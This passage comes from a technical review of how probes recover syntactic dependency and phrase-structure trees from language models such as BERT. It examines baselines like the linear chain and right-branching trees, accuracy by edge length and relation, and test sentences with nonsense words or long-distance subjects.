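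| BERT, crossing edges allowed | 51.5 | 33.2 | |
| Right chain | 49.5 | 35.0 | 39.9 |
| Left chain | 20.6 | 10.7 | |
| Random BERT | 16.9 | 10.2 | |

How well BERT appears to do depends on the baseline. On PUD, its best directed score is 31.5 points above that of a randomly initialised BERT but only 6.7 above the right chain's. Trees built in the other two ways score below the chain. Wu and colleagues concluded from the directed scores that the relations BERT has learned are mostly "simple and local ones".

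They put more weight on the undirected scores, where BERT's lead over the right chain grows to 12.2 points. Ignoring direction adds 10.4 points to BERT's score, partly because BERT often makes the preposition the head in phrases like "on Sunday", where UD chooses the noun. It adds only 4.9 points to the chain's score, because most English edges between neighbours already point to the next word. BERT's lead is evidence of something beyond adjacency, but it closes only a fifth of the gap between the chain and a perfect score. Chi and colleagues' trained probe closed two thirds of the corresponding gap on a different English UD treebank. The trained probe could be finding syntax that masking misses or learning some of the syntax itself.

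*What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?* (Buder-Gröndahl, 2024), a replication with the same scores, questions whether the relations are mostly local. The average distance between a word and its head is 3.66 positions in BERT's trees and 3.52 in the gold trees, so BERT's errors do not come from a general preference for nearby words. The most common error is attaching a word to the root of the sentence, which accounts for 35% of wrong heads. BERT gets the head wrong for 24% of subjects of the main verb, but for 92% of subjects in complement clauses, such as "she left" in "I think she left".

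One of his examples, "then the commercial ends", shows how little we can learn about this from the score. BERT attaches all three other words to "ends", which is wrong only for "the". The linear tree wrongly links "then" to "the" and gets the other two edges right. Both trees score 67%, though BERT's error is one that no chain would make. The average length of BERT's edges doesn't show which are correct either. Most of its correct edges could link neighbouring words and the average could still be long, because its wrong attachments to the root are often long.

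*Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) tests another training-free method. It uses language models to estimate how much seeing one word raises the probability of another, given the rest of the sentence, and joins the words with the strongest links into a tree. These trees match gold edges slightly less often than the chain, which joins each word to the next. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still presents perturbed masking as a way to avoid measuring what the probe itself learns, and says it shows that BERT encodes "rich syntactic structures".

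### Right-branching trees, the chain's counterpart

Wu and colleagues also extracted phrase-structure trees, which divide a sentence into nested phrases. The equivalent of the linear tree is the right-branching tree, which splits off the first word, then the next, and so on. For "The keys to the cabinet are big", it correctly groups "are big" but wrongly groups "cabinet are big". English phrases tend to branch to the right, so this tree does well without using any information about the words.

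The MART parser starts with the whole sentence and repeatedly splits it where words have a high impact on each other within each part and a low impact across the split. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of gold phrases found. On the Penn Treebank test section, MART scored 42.1 and right-branching trees scored 39.8. On sentences of up to ten words, the scores were 58.0 and 56.7.

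The averages hide large differences between kinds of phrase. The table gives the percentage of each that the methods found in the test section.

| Phrase type | MART with BERT | Right-branching |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 44.6 | 25.0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 50.6 | 42.4 |
| Verb phrase | 47.0 | 71.8 |
| Clause with a conjunction such as "because" | 51.9 | 68.8 |

Wu and colleagues highlight the last row because MART finds over three times as many of these clauses as a neural network designed to discover phrase structure. But the right-branching tree finds even more. Noun phrases are better evidence for BERT because they often end mid-sentence, where a right-branching tree cannot place a boundary.

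*Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence* (Niu, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares MART's trees with right-branching trees. On the test section, MART's trees had an F1 of 56.1 against the right-branching trees, but only 42.1 against the gold trees. On the short sentences, the figures were 78.6 and 58.0. With random vectors in place of BERT's, MART still scored 29.7 on the test section, so the parser supplies much of the structure by itself.

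They also tested the method's assumption that words in the same phrase affect each other more. For two neighbouring words, they measured how far up the tree the first phrase containing both is. The impact of one neighbour on the other should fall as this height rises, giving a strong negative correlation. Instead, the correlations were weak and positive, averaging about 0.2 to 0.26 on the test section.

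Niu and colleagues responded by returning to a trained probe. Their RH Probe receives up to three inputs: word vectors, part-of-speech tags and the heights just described, which they call RH distances after Roark and Hollingshead. Niu and colleagues prove that the sequence of RH distances fully determines a tree if every phrase splits in two. The probe outputs the tree as a string of brackets and labels. The experiments remove an input during training or replace it with noise during testing, and a drop in the score means that the input was useful.

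The results are less clear than their conclusion that BERT contains important syntactic information but not enough to reproduce the trees. With tags and RH distances as inputs, the probe got the exact unlabelled tree in 8.0% of sentences, and adding BERT's vectors reduced this to 5.5%. However, BERT's vectors very slightly reduced the number of edits needed to correct the output. Static word vectors reduced the number of edits more than BERT's did, and lowered the share of exact trees only marginally. The RH distances alone determine the tree, so a score of 8% also shows that the probe is a weak parser, and its errors are hard to attribute to the vectors. The probe also reads its inputs in sequence, so it still has word order when the vectors are removed.

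### Parsers that prefer one side

MART's high score with random vectors reflects a wider problem. In *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) examined an earlier parser that several papers had used to find phrase structure in language models. The parser gives each word a score and splits every phrase at the highest-scoring word. They proved that it cannot produce some trees. For a five-word sentence it can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees, and the share falls towards zero as sentences get longer.

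The parser also prefers right-branching trees. With random scores, it is twice as likely to produce a phrase of a given length at the end of a sentence as at the beginning. Dyer and colleagues showed the effect on a standard recurrent language model by changing only which side of the split receives the highest-scoring word. One choice gave an F1 of 47.0 on the Penn Treebank test section, and the other gave 33.8.

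Wu and colleagues knew of this work and gave MART a similar bias to make the comparison with earlier systems fair. They reported that removing the bias lowered the score by only 0.9 points. That drop would still reduce the lead over right-branching trees from 2.3 points to 1.4.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, devised a general test for such biases. They reversed the word order of their English text, so that right-branching trees became left-branching, and trained a new BERT on the reversed text. An unbiased parser should do equally well in both directions.

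| Method | English | Reversed English |
|---|---|---|
| MART, random scores | 26.1 | 15.4 |
| MART, BERT | 35.8 | 19.5 |
| Unbiased parser, random scores | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Unbiased parser, BERT | 24.9 | 25.2 |
| Right-branching tree | 35.8 | 10.4 |

MART is clearly biased, and with this BERT it only equals the right-branching tree on normal English. Li and colleagues trained this BERT on much less text than the original, which lowers all its scores, and they don't say whether they switched off MART's added bias. The unbiased parser scores lower on English, but its score is better evidence of syntax, because BERT adds almost seven points to random scores in both directions.

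But reversal would not detect the linear tree. Words that are neighbours in a sentence are still neighbours when we read it backwards, so the linear tree has the same UUAS in both directions and would pass as unbiased. The test works for dependency trees only if we score the direction of each dependency. Reversing PUD would turn the right chain into the left chain and reduce its directed score from 35.0 to 10.7.

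### Attention scores and the missing chain

Probing without training is still in use. In *An Information-Theoretic Parameter-Free Bayesian Framework for Probing Labeled Dependency Trees*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use attention scores from several open-source language models to extract trees whose edges are labeled with grammatical relations. Attention scores are the weights that set how much one token takes from another. A model computes many sets of these weights in parallel, each in a separate attention head.

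According to the accompanying code, ChristLBUPT's *IPBP*, the method estimates the distribution of each head's scores for each grammatical relation. It uses these distributions to calculate the mutual information between heads and relations, and then to find the most probable tree. No neural network needs training, but the method still learns from gold trees, because the distributions for each relation have to come from annotated sentences. It does so in a simpler and more transparent way than a trained probe.

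The code includes four baselines. Probeless and IoU need no training, while LFF and V-Network train neural networks. Each baseline replaces only the mutual information in the procedure. These comparisons can show whether mutual information is a good way to judge attention heads, but not how many edges a method would find from position alone. The code does not list a linear tree, though it also lacks many of the experiments that Liu and colleagues added during peer review.

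A linear tree would be especially informative here. Suppose an attention head always attends to the next word. Its scores would differ between determiners, which usually come just before their nouns, and subjects, which are often further from their verbs. The head would therefore have high mutual information with grammatical relations and help to recover real edges, even though it responds only to position. Using no trained probe rules out one explanation for a high score, but every edge between neighbours still counts in full.

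## Splitting the score by dependency length and relation type

The linear tree contains every edge between neighbouring words, so a probe can beat it only on edges longer than one position. Published totals are often enough to estimate roughly how well the probe does on those longer edges.

### Working out the score on longer edges

Let p be the adjacency share, a the proportion of neighbouring edges that a probe finds, and b the proportion of longer edges that it finds. Then

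UUAS = p · a + (1 − p) · b

For the linear tree, a is 1 and b is 0, which leaves p. Papers usually report UUAS and sometimes p, but rarely a or b. Rearranging gives b = (UUAS − p · a) / (1 − p). No probe can find more than all of the neighbouring edges, so b is lowest when a is 1:

b ≥ (UUAS − p) / (1 − p)

On the test section of the Penn Treebank, p is 48.9% and BERT-large scores 82.5, so b is at least 33.6/51.1, or 66%. This means BERT-large recovers at least about 15,900 of the 24,200 longer edges. The table applies the formula to the other vectors that Hewitt and Manning tested. The last column shows what b would be if the probe found only 90% of the neighbouring edges.

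| Vectors | UUAS | Minimum share of longer edges found | Share if 90% of neighbouring edges are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECAY0 | 51.7 | 5% | 15% |
| PROJ0 | 59.8 | 21% | 31% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 55% | 65% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 60% | 70% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 66% | 75% |

The chain alone cannot explain BERT-large's score, because it recovers none of the longer edges (b = 0). But PROJ0, whose network is random, also recovers at least 21% of them. The true gap between PROJ0 and BERT-large could be smaller than the gap between their minimums. If PROJ0 found 80% of the neighbouring edges and BERT-large found 95%, they would recover about 40% and 70% of the longer ones.

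The same formula produced the "share of the gap closed" for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, which ranges from 37% in Arabic to 71% in German. These figures are therefore also minimums for the share closed on longer edges.

Some longer edges are easy to find. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) reports a median edge length of 2 and a mean of 3.62 in 13 UD treebanks, counting punctuation. Only 6.7% of edges cover more than ten tokens. Many of the edges that the linear tree misses are therefore short, like the one between "the" and "car" in "the red car", which a probe can find from word identity and position.

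We can test longer edges by raising the length cutoff. If P is the share of edges up to the cutoff, a probe must find at least (UUAS − P) / (1 − P) of the edges beyond it. If 70% of edges were at most three positions long, BERT-large would have to find at least 42% of the rest, while PROJ0 could have missed them all. Once P reaches 82.5%, the minimum for BERT-large is also zero, so we can't tell from its total score whether it found any of the longer edges.

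The minimum is also zero for any method that scores below the linear tree, even if it finds many longer edges. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* reports the actual split for its training-free trees, which join words that make each other more probable. The scores below are percentages on the development section of the Penn Treebank.

| Source of the tree | UUAS | Neighbouring edges found | Longer edges found |
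|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 22 | 34 | 10 |
| Linear tree | 49 | 100 | 0 |
| BERT-large | 47 | 81 | 13 |
| DistilBERT | 48 | 72 | 24 |
| XLNet-base | 45 | 66 | 25 |

BERT-large has a higher UUAS than XLNet-base but finds only about half as many of the longer edges, barely more than random scores do. About 72% of the edges in BERT-large's trees join neighbours, compared with 49% in the gold trees, and only 55% of BERT-large's neighbour edges are correct. It therefore ranks higher by UUAS because its trees are more like the chain. The paper suggests that XLNet depends less on neighbours because it is trained to predict words in many different orders.

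### Accuracy by distance, depth and surprisal

Researchers who have the predicted trees can count the edges found at every length, so they don't need a minimum. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* does this for Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large on English web text from a UD treebank. For each model, the researchers trained probes on layer 16 with 11,827 sentences and tested them on another 1,869.

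They used both the structural probe and the Polar Probe, which adds a second loss term that rewards edges of the same grammatical type for pointing in the same direction in the transformed space. An edge's direction then indicates its type and which word is the head, while its length still represents tree distance.

For every gold edge, they recorded whether the predicted tree contained it and compared the results with three properties:

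- the linear distance between the two words
- the depth of the head, meaning its number of edges from the root
- the surprisal of each word, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the language model gave the word after reading the preceding text

Accuracy fell with both linear distance and depth. For heads ten edges below the root, the trained probe did about as well as a spanning tree built from the model's raw vectors without B. Surprisal had little or no effect. The probes seem to find an edge about equally well whether its words are predictable or unexpected, which counts against the idea that they mostly pick up familiar word combinations.

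These properties overlap, since edges deep in the tree may also tend to be longer or shorter than average. To separate their effects, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. They used a gold edge's linear distance, the depth of its head and the surprisal of its two words to predict whether the Polar Probe would find it. They trained the forest on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeated this five times, and measured how much each property contributed to the predictions. A random forest does not show whether a property makes an edge easier or harder to find, so they trained a linear classifier on the same data to determine this.

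Distance and depth again had the largest effects, and both lowered accuracy. The two surprisal values had weaker and less consistent effects. But the main analysis leaves out sentence length, which could account for some of the effects of distance and depth. A long edge or a very deep head needs a long sentence, and long sentences have more possible wrong edges. The team also saw accuracy fall in constructed sentences that vary distance and depth separately.

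The paper describes the result as a bias towards linking closer words. The curves for natural text support only part of this claim, because they cover only gold edges. A probe with this bias would also link neighbours that have no gold edge between them, and those mistakes aren't included in a count of missed gold edges. The figures above for training-free trees are more informative because they include how many of the predicted edges between neighbours were correct.

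### A linear baseline with added noise

One of the baselines in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* resembles the linear tree but can score lower. It sets the distance between words i and j to

|i − j| + εᵢⱼ

where εᵢⱼ is a random number drawn separately for each pair of words.

Small random numbers leave the chain intact, but larger ones can change it. For example, if the random numbers for "the red car" are 0.9 for the–red, 0 for red–car and −0.3 for the–car, the distances become 1.9, 1.0 and 1.7. The spanning tree then joins "car" to both of the other words, so in this case the noise happens to produce the gold tree.

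Noise usually lowers the UUAS. Gold edges become rarer as length increases, so a more distant pair is usually less likely to be a gold edge than the neighbouring pair it replaces. When the random numbers are very large, word order no longer matters and the expected UUAS drops to that of a random tree, which is 10% in a 20-word sentence. The exact linear tree scores 41.5% on the English UD trees that Chi and colleagues used, so a noisy version could score anywhere from roughly 10% to 41.5%, depending on the noise.

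The paper does not specify the distribution or size of the random numbers, so its statement that probes perform "far beyond a linear distance baseline" is hard to interpret, although trained probes generally beat the exact linear tree by a wide margin too. Noise is useful in a plot of accuracy against distance, because the exact linear tree scores 100% at distance 1 and zero everywhere else, while the noisy version finds a few longer edges and so provides a nonzero baseline at longer distances. A fair overall comparison still needs the exact tree, which is just as easy to compute and has no settings to choose.

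### Scores for individual relations

Edges of the same length can have very different grammatical relations, so Vigneaux and colleagues split UUAS by relation. Their undirected attachment score by label, or UASL, is the share of gold edges of one relation that the predicted trees contain. UUAS is the average of these scores, weighted by how many edges each relation has. The probe doesn't use the labels, so UASL measures only whether it joins the right words.

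They scored 42 Penn Treebank relations in the five models they probed, including BERT-base. The table shows where some of these relations rank in BERT-base. The third column gives each relation's 90th-percentile edge length.

| Relation | Edges in the test section | 90% are at most this long | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a fixed phrase ("as well as") | 88 | 1 | top |
| Passive auxiliary ("was sold") | 435 | 2 | top |
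| "There" in "there is" | 57 | 4 | top |
| Adjective and noun | 3,481 | 2 | upper middle |
| Copula ("are big") | 578 | 4 | upper middle |
| Conjunction and the word it attaches to | 1,383 | 11 | middle |
| Noun and the verb of its relative clause | 455 | 9 | lower middle |
| Two coordinated words | 1,350 | 13 | lower middle |
| Loosely joined clauses | 95 | 17 | bottom |
| Verb and the verb of an adverbial clause | 372 | 17 | bottom |

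Adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", score lowest of these. Rarity does not explain the ranking, because passive auxiliaries are about as common as adverbial clauses but score far higher, and the "there" relation scores very well with even fewer edges than loosely joined clauses. The highest-scoring relations tend to be short and to involve a small set of words, while the lowest-scoring ones link two clauses.

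The total score barely reflects those failures. Five relations make up half of the edges in the test section: prepositions and the words they modify, prepositions and their objects, determiners and nouns, nouns in compounds, and subjects and verbs. The bottom two relations in the table make up 1% of the edges, so a probe that missed all of them would lose only one point of UUAS.

Vigneaux and colleagues also plotted each relation's score against linear distance. In all five models, the score averaged over relations falls steeply over the first few words and then levels off. They fitted the function a + b ln δ, where δ is the distance, to each relation's scores at each layer. In BERT-base, the fit accounts for a median of 78% of the variation with distance, and it is nearly perfect for negation, copulas and auxiliaries.

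Complement clauses, like "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", are an exception, because their score hardly changes with distance. The edge joins "think" to "needs", and in the treebank such edges cover the widest range of distances of any relation. The average curve declines partly because the mix of relations changes with distance. Auxiliaries and adjectives drop out after a few positions, leaving mostly relations that link clauses.

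### How much distance and vocabulary explain

To find out what makes some relations harder than others, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a regression to the 42 scores. It uses the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of distance, and a measure of how diverse a relation's heads are. The measure is a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's edges that have the word x as their head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of the vectors for x and y, from 0 to 1. Suppose two words each serve as the head half of the time. If their similarity is 0, H is 1 bit. If it is 0.8, H is only 0.15 bits, because the relation almost always has the same kind of head.

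For BERT-base, the fitted equation is

UASL ≈ 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 mean(ln δ) + 0.163 sd(ln δ)

Doubling every distance in a relation lowers its predicted score by about 17 points, and each additional bit of diversity among the heads lowers it by about 8. Diversity among the dependents had no similarly significant effect. A greater spread of distances raises the score because, at the same mean distance, a relation with more spread can combine many short edges, which are easy to find, with a few very long ones.

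The equation explains about 74% of the variance between relations in BERT-base (R² = 0.736). In the other models, R² ranges from 0.609 to 0.746, and the coefficients have the same signs and similar sizes. The effect of spread is not statistically significant in ModernBERT. Measuring similarity with BERT's own vectors instead of separate word vectors changes little.

Distance and vocabulary explain 74% of the weighted variation among 42 relation averages, not 74% of the probe's successes on individual edges. The regression weights each average by its number of edges, so the five largest relations carry half of the weight. The result may also partly reflect how often each relation joins neighbouring words. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* found that relations with shorter edges seemed to score higher, but the pattern disappeared when all edges between neighbours were removed.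 Its trees came from word probabilities, whereas the curves here are for a trained probe and show a decline beyond distance 1. Repeating the regression without edges between neighbours would show how much of the effect of distance remains.

Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their analysis on the RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences. The effect of distance disappeared, R² fell to 0.195, and fixed phrases went from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. They concluded that the original pattern does not come from the treebank or the scoring method. But the probe did no better than random trees on this model, and a random tree is equally likely to join any two words in a sentence, so the accuracy of random trees can't fall with distance. The test shows that the pattern disappears when the probe fails. It would be more useful on vectors from which a probe can recover some edges, such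 as PROJ0.

### Why accuracy falls with distance

The decline could accurately reflect that the language model represents long dependencies less well. It could also come from a probe biased towards short edges, in which case the score understates what the model encodes about long dependencies.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* lists several possible causes, including training data dominated by edges of length one. But the structural probe's loss covers all pairs of words, not just edges, so the important factor is how rarely distant words share an edge. A 20-word sentence has ten pairs of words ten positions apart, and in most sentences few or none of them are edges. When the vectors don't clearly determine the tree distance for such a pair, the probe minimises its expected error by predicting the median distance for similar pairs, which is probably several edges. About half of neighbouring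 pairs are edges, so their median is 1 or 2. The same uncertainty therefore lowers accuracy much more on long edges than on short ones.

The spanning tree adds to the problem. Suppose a probe has found every edge of a tree except one. The algorithm then joins the two remaining parts by the shortest predicted distance between them, so the correct pair of words must have a shorter predicted distance than every other pair that would connect them. In a 20-word sentence, there are 18 other pairs if the edge attaches a word at the end of a branch, but 99 if it joins two ten-word clauses. Even if the probe predicted all distances equally well, it would tend to miss more of the edges that connect clauses, and those are often long.

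Both effects come from the method, but they cannot explain differences between layers. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of the models were more likely to yield long dependencies. The training sentences, the loss and the algorithm were the same for every layer, so the improvement must come from the vectors. This improvement fits the finding in *Derivational Probing* that BERT builds syntactic trees from the bottom up, starting with small phrases. So at least in the early layers, many long dependencies are missing because the model has not yet represented them in a form the probe can use.

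The flat curve for complement clauses is evidence against a general bias towards close words, which should lower the score of every relation as distance grows. The curve may be flat because newspapers use verbs such as "said" and "think" so often with complement clauses that BERT's vectors mark the connection clearly. A bias that affects the score only when the vectors mark a connection less clearly would fit both this curve and the decline for other relations.

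Accuracy at a given dependency length depends on the annotation scheme as well as the vectors. Kulmizev and colleagues found that probes trained on UD trees did better than those trained on SUD trees for edges spanning two or more positions, although the advantage faded beyond ten. SUD edges are shorter on average, so a preference for short edges would have favoured SUD. The two schemes gave equal accuracy on sentences of up to ten words, but SUD fell behind as sentences grew longer. This fits the earlier evidence that SUD's lower accuracy comes from its taller trees, not from edge length.

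Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared a linear probe on multilingual BERT with a full parser that could adjust BERT's weights during training. Over 13 languages, the parser found 92.1% of heads and the probe 69.7%. Both were less accurate on long edges, but the parser made fewer errors there. It had learned from the same treebanks, so a method can do better than the probe on long edges even if the training data contain few of them. However, the parser trained 183 million parameters, compared with the probe's 127,000, and could have added information about long dependencies to BERT's vectors instead of finding it there.

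They also measured how accurately the probe and the parser labelled each word's relation. The probe was about as accurate as the parser for most function words and for coordinated words, but less accurate for clauses that serve as subjects or complements. Labelling a relation can be much easier than finding the other end of the edge. A probe may correctly label "ate" as the second of two coordinated verbs but link it to the wrong earlier verb, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that coordinated words were among the harder ones to attach.

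The differences between layers suggest that the probe does not cause the whole decline, although the loss and the spanning tree would probably cause some decline with any imperfect vectors. An experiment could separate the probe's contribution from the model's by keeping the language model fixed and giving long gold edges more weight in the probe's loss. If accuracy on long edges in unseen sentences rose well above that of a random network probed in the same way, the original probe had failed to extract information that the model already encoded. If accuracy barely rose, the problem would more likely lie in the model's vectors or in the restriction to a linear map, and a nonlinear probe could test the second possibility.

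## Test sentences that remove word meaning or set syntax against nearness

In ordinary text, different cues often point to the same edge. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" stands next to "chased", dogs often chase things, and "dog" is the subject. A probe could find this edge from any of these cues, so its accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show which one it uses. Researchers have therefore written test sentences that remove one of the cues or make it point to the wrong word.

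### Nonsense words in unchanged trees

*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* tests probes on sentences with word meaning removed. It replaces the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English UD treebank with invented words of the same grammatical form, wherever a suitable one was available. Function words, word order and regular endings stay the same, so "I enjoyed your presentations very much" becomes "I povicated your briticists very much". The corpus is named after "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's poem full of made-up words that still reads like English.

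Each new sentence also keeps the gold tree of the original, so the linear tree's score doesn't change. In this example, the linear tree contains three of the five gold edges in both versions. The majority tree depends only on word positions and sentence length, so its score on the whole corpus stays the same too. If a probe scores lower on the nonsense text, its lead over both baselines therefore shrinks by the same number of points.

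The researchers trained two probes on ordinary text and tested them on both ordinary and nonsense text. The perceptron probe has the structural probe's parameters but a parser's training loss. Its UUAS was 15.4 points lower on the nonsense text, averaged over the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but all three models still beat every baseline. BERT led static word vectors with position codes by 20.4 points on the nonsense text, which means that much of its advantage does not depend on familiar words.

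The structural probe, scored by DSpr, did worse. BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the linear tree's 0.584. The majority tree scores the same on both versions, so BERT's own DSpr fell by only 0.041, but its lead was so small that this drop removed half of it.

The lead on ordinary text is surprisingly small, given that Chi and colleagues' probe on multilingual BERT beat the linear tree by 0.25 on English UD. The majority tree may have a much higher DSpr than the linear tree, but the method could also have lowered the probes' scores. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* reports in its appendix that only every fourth layer was probed. When a model split a word into pieces, the study used the vector of the first piece, whereas many others average the pieces.

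Using only the first piece of a word matters more for invented words, because a model is more likely to split a word it has never seen. If the first piece of "povicated" is "pov", the probe gets no vector for the piece with the ending "-ed". BERT reads in both directions, so its vector for "pov" can still include information about the ending. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for "pov" can't contain anything about the rest of the word. That GPT-2 falls below the linear tree is therefore weak evidence about its syntax. An easy check would be to average the vectors for all of a word's pieces.

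The researchers make no claim about what the models know. They note that the probes were trained only on normal text, so the lower scores may reflect a weakness of the probes. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but the researchers did not have enough invented words for that. They conclude only that existing probes use semantic cues and should not be cited as evidence about syntax.

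Even the first half of that conclusion needs qualifying, because replacing a word removes some grammar along with its meaning. English speakers know that "enjoy" takes an object and "sleep" doesn't. This property, called valency, is part of grammar, but it belongs to individual words, so nobody can know it for a made-up word like "povicate". Some of the 15.4 points may therefore come from lost valency rather than lost meaning.

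### Improbable sentences made of real words

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) tried to remove word meaning while keeping valency. They replaced each content word with a real word that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its own dependents. For example, only a verb that has occurred with both a subject and an object can replace a verb that has both. Language-specific rules repair details such as the choice between "a" and "an".

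They did this for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and asked native speakers to judge some of the results. The speakers accepted 78% of the English sentences as grammatical, 73% of the German and 87% of the French. For an older method that matches only parts of speech and word forms, they accepted 36%, 10% and 0%. The samples were small, with 39 English sentences and 30 French ones, but the differences are large.

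Arps and colleagues then tested the linear probe of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, which predicts directed and labelled trees. Its scores fell on the new sentences, more for left-to-right models than for models like BERT, and more for finding heads than for labelling relations. The larger drop for heads is plausible because a word's form and position often show that it is a determiner or a subject, while familiar word combinations would help most in choosing its head among several candidates.

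The probe kept most of its performance on nonsense text, which Arps and colleagues take as a sign that it learns syntax independently of semantics. But the share of a score that remains can be misleading, because the linear tree ignores the words and so keeps its whole score. Multilingual BERT's UUAS could drop from the 80.1 that Chi and colleagues report for English to the linear tree's 41.5, and it would still keep 52% of its score. The linear tree scores lower when edge direction counts, but the problem is the same. The probe's lead over the linear tree is a better measure, and by that measure the losses on nonsense text look larger.

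### Moving the subject away from its verb

When only the words are changed, words near each other still tend to be syntactically linked. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* separates nearness from syntax with 80,000 sentences generated from a small grammar. The researchers trained structural and Polar Probes on natural web text, then measured how often the predicted tree joined a subject to its verb. The sentences below illustrate the paper's constructions.

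| Sentence | Subject and verb | Linear distance | In the linear tree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse quickly and silently moves | mouse–moves | 4 | no |
| The mouse by the cat moves | mouse–moves | 4 | no |
| The cat that the fox chases moves | cat–moves | 5 | no |
| | fox–chases | 1 | yes |
| The cat believes that the mouse moves | cat–believes | 1 | yes |
| | mouse–moves | 1 | yes |

The adverbs in the first sentence add distance without adding another noun that could be the subject. At a distance of three positions, accuracy had already dropped by about 40 percentage points. It fell more slowly for the Polar Probe, which also learns the type and direction of each edge. The linear tree can't find edges longer than one position, so the probes have learned more than adjacency, but they still depend on it heavily.

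Some of the drop may come from how odd the sentences are. One of them, "the grandma below a friend gently eagerly playfully happily and nervously plays", is unlike anything in the probes' training text. A good control would put the same adverbs after the verb. "The mouse moves quickly and silently" has the same words and edges as the version with the adverbs before the verb, but the subject is next to its verb. If accuracy stayed low on these sentences, strange strings of adverbs would be part of the cause.

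In "The mouse by the cat moves", the noun next to the verb is not its subject. With even one prepositional phrase like "by the cat" in between, the Polar Probe tends to join "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and wrong parses outnumber correct ones. A tree can't contain a loop, so a tree with both of these edges must leave out the gold edge between "mouse" and "cat". The paper reports that the probe also recovers the edge between the preposition and its noun less accurately.

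UUAS would only partly reflect this failure. If the missing edge between "mouse" and "cat" is the only mistake, the tree still scores 80%, twice the linear tree's 40%. The accuracy of the subject–verb edge doesn't reflect the failure at all, because that edge is in the tree. Researchers have to check which other words the probe joins to the verb to detect the error, as they did here.

The errors depend on number agreement as well as on which noun is nearest the verb. The Polar Probe made more mistakes when the two nouns had the same number, as in "the mouse by the cat moves", than when they differed, as in "the mouse by the cats moves", even though the nouns are in the same positions. The probe's distances therefore also reflect whether a noun could agree with the verb, which helps it reject the wrong noun. Giving the verb the wrong form, as in "the mouse by the cat move", led to more errors.

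BERT-large was somewhat less prone to the error than Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, which process text from left to right. BERT can adjust the vectors for both "mouse" and "moves", but in the other two models the vector for "mouse" is final before the model reaches "moves", so only the verb's vector can reflect which noun is the subject.

### Embedded clauses where the chain is right

Nested clauses show the opposite failure, in which a probe misses edges that the chain finds. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are adjacent, while "cat" and "chases" are five positions apart and "mouse" and "moves" are nine apart. Linguists call this nesting centre embedding, and people find it very hard to understand beyond two levels.

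In a sentence with nested word pairs, the probes did best on the innermost pair, even though it is deepest in the tree, so distance mattered more than depth. But as researchers added levels of nesting, accuracy on the innermost pair declined, even though its two words remained neighbours and the linear tree would find the pair every time.

On this innermost pair, distances between the models' raw vectors did as well as the trained probes. The researchers attribute this to the words being neighbours, since their vectors may already be similar before the probe transforms them. A correct edge here is therefore no evidence for a special syntactic subspace, because the matrix B does not improve on the raw vectors.

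Right-branching sentences keep every subject next to its verb. In "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves", the linear tree contains all three subject–verb edges. The probes' accuracy declined with depth but recovered somewhat at the end of the sentence, so it was highest in the first and last clauses. Distance can't explain this pattern, since the distance between subject and verb is always 1. The errors also show that a trained probe can miss edges between neighbouring words.

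As in natural text, word predictability made little difference. In sentences with one prepositional phrase, accuracy rose slightly when the verb was surprising and fell slightly when the subject was. The researchers suggest that probes should therefore generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deep dependencies. The losses on nonsense text are hard to reconcile with this, but the model has learned vectors for surprising real words and not for invented ones. Arps and colleagues provide a closer test with improbable sentences made of real words, and scores fell there too.

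### Same tree and same positions, different verbs

The chain would not affect a comparison between two sentences with the same positions and the same gold tree. *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models* (Kennedy, 2025) compares sentences such as "They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him". Their dependency trees are identical, but many linguists analyse them differently. "Wanted" has its own subject, the people who do the wanting, but "seemed" does not, which is why we can say "It seemed that they annoyed him" but not "It wanted that they annoyed him".

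Generative syntax, the tradition that began with Noam Chomsky, attributes the contrast to unpronounced structure. With "seemed", a raising verb, "they" starts as the subject of "annoy" and moves to the front. With "wanted", a control verb, "annoy" has a silent subject that refers back to "they", and the lower clause has an extra layer around it. If a model represents this layer, distances from "they" to words in the lower clause should be longer with "wanted" than with "seemed".

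Kennedy built 33,120 sentences from six control verbs and six raising verbs, and tested them with probes trained on the Penn Treebank for eight models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families. The table gives average predicted distances, excluding word pairs where the predicted tree had a relevant error.

| Pair | Gold distance | Control ("wanted") | Raising ("seemed") | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
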